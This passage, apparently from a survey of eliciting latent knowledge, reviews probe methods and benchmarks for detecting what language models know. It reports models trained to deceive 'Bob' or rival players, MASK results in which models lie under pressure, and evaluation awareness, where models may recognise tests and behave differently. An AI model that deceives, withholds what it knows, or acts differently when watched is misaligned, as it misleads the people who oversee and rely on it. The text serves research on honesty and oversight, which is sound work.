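One response is to do without human answers altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and makes two copies, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It records the hidden state for each copy and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states or all the "No" states, so that the last word itself does not dominate. It then looks for a linear probe that gives the copies probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true with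 a low value of

$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes giving both copies 0.5. If "Are cats mammals? Yes" gets 0.9 and the "No" version gets 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own output probabilities, adjusted so that both answers came up equally often, reached 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the unsupervised probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result, though from only one model, was early evidence that a probe can stay accurate when a model's outputs become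 less accurate.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has no special connection to truth. For any property that some questions have and others lack, a probe that outputs $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for questions with the property, and the reverse for the others, has a loss of zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments in which they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly.

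In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and then gave her opinion of the review. The experimenters had chosen that opinion at random, and the probes learned it. These probes resemble the human simulator, since they track what somebody in the text believes.

### Models that err for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which the researchers know the correct answers but the model's output is unreliable. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

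Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

All three AUROCs measure how well a score separates true from false. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. A value of 0 means the probe being tested does no better than the floor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling.

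The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the training set contained only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and the test set only the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap.

Some of this success could come from errors that require the model to compute the truth. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model has to work out the true sum to give Bob's wrong answer. But in another dataset, Bob judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words like "not", so the model can give his answer without working out the correct one. The best method recovered 81% of the gap on addition and 86% on the sentences, so the truth could still be read from the model even where the wrong answer did not depend on it.

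Like the M-ratio, the measure becomes unstable when its denominator is small. On a dataset about capital cities, where the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93, the same method scored −1.03 even though its AUROC was only about 0.04 below the floor.

A probe trained with correct answers on Bob's own prompts reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's. The hidden states for Bob's prompts therefore contained nearly all the information, and the shortfall came from transferring a probe from one context to another. Transfer worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer whose above-chance AUROC on the training context is at least 95% of the best layer's, a rule that needs no labels from untruthful contexts.

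They also tried detecting only whether the model is working in an unusual way. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the vault example to describe the aim, which is to distinguish cases where the model predicts a safe diamond because it will be safe from cases where it predicts one because someone will tamper with the cameras. A detector that learned the normal pattern of probe scores from Alice's easy questions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector could have picked up the different names in the prompts, but it did noticeably worse on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the names are unlikely to explain the whole result.

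### Later tests of weak supervision

Later work continued this line with some success. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalize reasonably well from limited supervision and may be a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that labels data by searching for answers the model can predict from one another. As its designers expected, the method did no better than guessing when the "right" answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, since a model's concept of good poetry does not include that preference.

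*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods under conditions closer to real use. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only from an easy task. When the prompt for a math problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

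Another test mixed math solutions with claims about what politics ought to achieve, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give the math solutions extreme scores and the political claims intermediate ones. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but none gave the math solutions much more extreme scores than the political claims, so their scores were poor guides to which questions the model could answer.

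Methods also had trouble when the training data contained almost no examples of what they had to detect. When at least 99% of the shell commands in the training data were safe, no method trained on them separated safe from malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labels from an unrelated easy task reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues could identify these failures because they had the correct answers. Someone using the same methods on questions that nobody can grade would see confident scores and no sign of the problem.

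### The true answer and the expected answer

A probe result can also look like evidence that a model has hidden the truth when it isn't. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. A code that changes on every trial determines which letter stands for which value, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

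Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards for answering falsely on rival trials, did so on every one. A final-layer probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, but a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had inverted its internal representation of the truth.

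This happens because the true bit and the expected answer are identical on every ally trial, so a probe trained only on those trials may track either one. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer ranks the true bit backward, and its scores for detecting each must add up to 1. The vault presents the same difficulty, because what is true and what a person would believe coincide on the training data.

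The comparison has limits. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and it had labels from rival trials. The secret bit is also in the prompt, so the probe may just read a copy of it. When the models had to infer the bit, none deceived reliably. The result shows that a score near zero is not evidence of lost information, but it doesn't solve the vault problem, because nobody can label the cases in which tampering fools everyone.

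Training a new probe for every prompt can also make the signal appear to reverse when the wording changes. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B. Separately trained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which suggests that some wordings reversed the signal. But a single probe, trained on a reference prompt and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14.

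### Inability and withholding

In the earlier worked example, the probe has an AUROC of 0.89 and the model's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.74. The model may be bad at turning its internal signal into a rating, or it may be able to give better ratings but not do so. Both cases can produce the same ratings, so no measure calculated from the ratings can distinguish them. A researcher can learn more by asking the same questions under different incentives and checking whether the report and the probe change together.

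One version would use a neutral prompt, a prompt that rewards accurate confidence ratings, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to hide what it knows. The details matter:

- The incentive has to come before the point where the probe reads the hidden state, or it could not affect the probe's score.
- The model should rate the same proposed answers in every condition. If it could change its answers, the report and the probe would face a different mix of right and wrong ones each time.
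- A single probe, trained on correctness with examples from all three conditions, should score all of them. This avoids both of the problems in Jayabahu's game.
- The incentive has to be unrelated to whether the proposed answer is right.

If $R$ and $P$ are the AUROCs of the report and the probe, the quantity of interest is

$$D=(R_{\text{neutral}}-R_{\text{conceal}})-(P_{\text{neutral}}-P_{\text{conceal}})$$

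If the report falls from 0.74 to 0.60 while the probe falls from 0.89 to 0.87, $D$ is 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12. Resampling whole questions gives an interval for $D$. The table lists the main outcomes.

| Report | Probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same in all conditions | Same | Probably inability, though the model might withhold in every condition |
| Better when accuracy pays | Same | The neutral report left out something the model could supply |
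| Worse when concealment pays | Same | The report follows the incentive while the information remains |
| Worse when concealment pays | Worse | The incentive changed what the model computes, or the probe follows the report |

If a model improves when accuracy is rewarded, that is weak evidence that it was holding back earlier, since a new prompt can help for unrelated reasons. For example, in the small model that answered "YES" to every logic problem, Villuri and colleagues found that the evidence was 4.6 standard deviations to the "YES" side of the model's criterion. Four worked examples in the prompt removed this offset and raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, with no change in incentives. AUROC is safer than accuracy here because it doesn't depend on where the criterion lies.

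The same study includes a check for cases where the model has nothing to withhold. The model read a series of moves that an ant made on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct. On long paths, the AUROC was 0.54 for the model's output scores and 0.58 for a probe. Neither carried much information, so concealment is not needed to explain the model's poor reports. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70.

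Researchers should also break down false answers by what the truth was. Two models in Jayabahu's game each gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so their answers were false about half the time by chance (47% and 54% of trials). Without the breakdown, these rates look like deception about half the time.

Even if the report drops clearly while the probe stays stable, that doesn't establish an intention to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish conditioned deception from tactical deception, in which an agent acts because of how the action will affect someone else's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining works. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, conditioning is the better explanation. Models trained to give Bob wrong answers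 may similarly have learned a response to his name, or even that the name changes which answer is right.

This suggests a fourth condition, in which the model has an incentive to conceal but the prompt makes clear that the listener can check the answer. A model that acts on what its listener will believe should stop concealing, while one that responds only to the cue should continue.

Planted behavior may also differ from behavior that arises in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead trains truthfulness probes on existing Chinese models. It chose among ten instructions and every layer of each model, which again requires examples with known answers.

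### Honesty without a probe

The most widely used version of the changed-incentive design uses only models' outputs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 test cases, each built around a checkable claim such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the claim. Others ask about it neutrally, three times directly and, for yes-or-no claims, twice more indirectly. If the neutral answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief.

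The benchmark then counts the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. A model that states a false belief it holds is therefore inaccurate but honest.

Among ten prominent models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty, scored as the share of cases without a lie, fell (−0.60). These models are old by now, but the opposite trends show why a test of factual accuracy can't replace a test of honesty. A model can improve its honesty score by evading the question, and no model made an explicitly honest statement in more than 46% of cases.

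MASK relies on the assumption that models are candid when they are not under pressure. If a model gives the same false answer with and without pressure, MASK scores it as honest but mistaken. The human simulator would do this, since it reports what people believe regardless of the incentive. MASK can therefore detect dishonesty only when a model changes its answer under pressure.

Smith and colleagues also doubt that all the responses recorded as lies are really lies. In one case, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction. Larger Gemini models rated most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

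Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, but after a MASK prompt, a request to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by leaving out obvious fiction and prompts that present new evidence. Using a probe in both conditions would be a further check, because a changed belief should affect the probe's output as well as the model's statement.

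### What an M-ratio leaves open

A high M-ratio does not show that a model is honest. Suppose an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1.68 gives 1,000 answers, using one high-confidence criterion on each side. It rates 469 answers high, of which 93% are right, and 531 low, of which 69% are right. If it calls these levels "99% sure" and "95% sure", it badly overstates its reliability, but its M-ratio is still 1 because the fit uses only the order of the ratings.

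The grading causes a deeper problem. If people who can't see the tampering grade the answers, they will mark the human simulator correct whenever it repeats their mistake. If its confidence also predicts their verdicts well, its M-ratio will be high, but that score would show skill at predicting the graders.

A low M-ratio doesn't show deceit either, because noisy ratings or a shifting confidence standard can also lower it. They could produce the same table of counts, and so the same M-ratio, as a model deliberately giving low confidence ratings to some of its correct answers. Even reversed ratings may have a cause other than deceit. The model whose output scores ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round had only mixed up which letter stood for which verdict.

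Efficiency measures are more useful for checking a report before anyone relies on it. A developer can compute them on questions with known answers, at several levels of difficulty and under several incentives. If the report fails there, nobody should trust it on questions whose answers are unknown. If it passes, relying on it for those questions still means assuming that the model behaves the same way when nobody can check.

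### Whether a model registers that it is being tested

That assumption fails if a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. This recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is an unusual case of latent knowledge because the unknown fact is the model's own state. Researchers can't look up whether a model took a particular prompt for a test the way they can look up the answer to a trivia question.

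Asking a model whether it was being tested is unreliable because the question may prompt the recognition, and waiting for it to mention the test gives a different result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two Claude models. When testers asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A drop in unprompted mentions therefore doesn't show that models recognize tests less often.

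Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models said with what a probe found. They computed the probe's direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated MASK prompts from real users' conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Another model read 3,000 outputs from each model and scored them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0.

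The two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts. The largest rank correlation at any layer of any model was below 0.19, though the correlation was limited because so few outputs scored above 0. In Olmo3-32B, 6.1% of outputs did, and a probe that ranked them all above the rest would still have a correlation of only about 0.41. In Nemotron, where 0.17% did, it would be about 0.07. The same limit applies to random directions, so they make a fairer comparison. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was no higher than the best for random directions.

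The AUROC above 0.7 shows that hidden states differ between two collections of prompts, but the collections also differ in topic and style, so it doesn't prove unspoken awareness. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing hidden states toward the evaluation side of the direction raised the average score for models' reports by 0.2 to 1.5 points, so the direction can influence what models report. But that doesn't show which unaltered prompts a model registered as tests.

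Donnelly and colleagues created the missing label by training Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. The trained model rarely mentions tests in its reasoning but still produces the sign, which gives a label for each answer.

The sign labels the recognition of exam-like questions fairly well, but it should not count as a general measure of awareness. It appeared on 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, but on only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the prompt stated that the model was under evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94%. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test item, but it did not track the original model's remarks about what a tester might intend. On two sets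 of tasks with tools, it stayed rare even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from hidden states, using methods built on the original model, which had no information about what the sign meant. They tested ten linear probes, a lens that translates hidden states into likely words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about hidden states. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method, measured just before the model began to reason.

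| Set of prompts | Linear probe | Lens | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because each is for the best of several versions on the same data. The puzzle results are also suspect, because a method could do well on the puzzles by using only the first word of the prompt. Whether that word was "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

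One of the ten probes came from the earlier study whose 16 pairs Heidari and colleagues used. Its median AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The models differ, but the result fits the concern that a probe can separate test prompts from ordinary ones without detecting when a model recognizes a test.

The predictions may be poor for at least two reasons. The methods may miss a state that is present, or the sign may come from a habit learned in training that has little to do with that state. A probe trained on the sign itself would help separate these explanations. Like the ceiling in the Alice and Bob experiments, it would show how much information the hidden states contain, in this case about the sign before it appears. If even that probe did badly, better ways of reading hidden states at that point would not help much.
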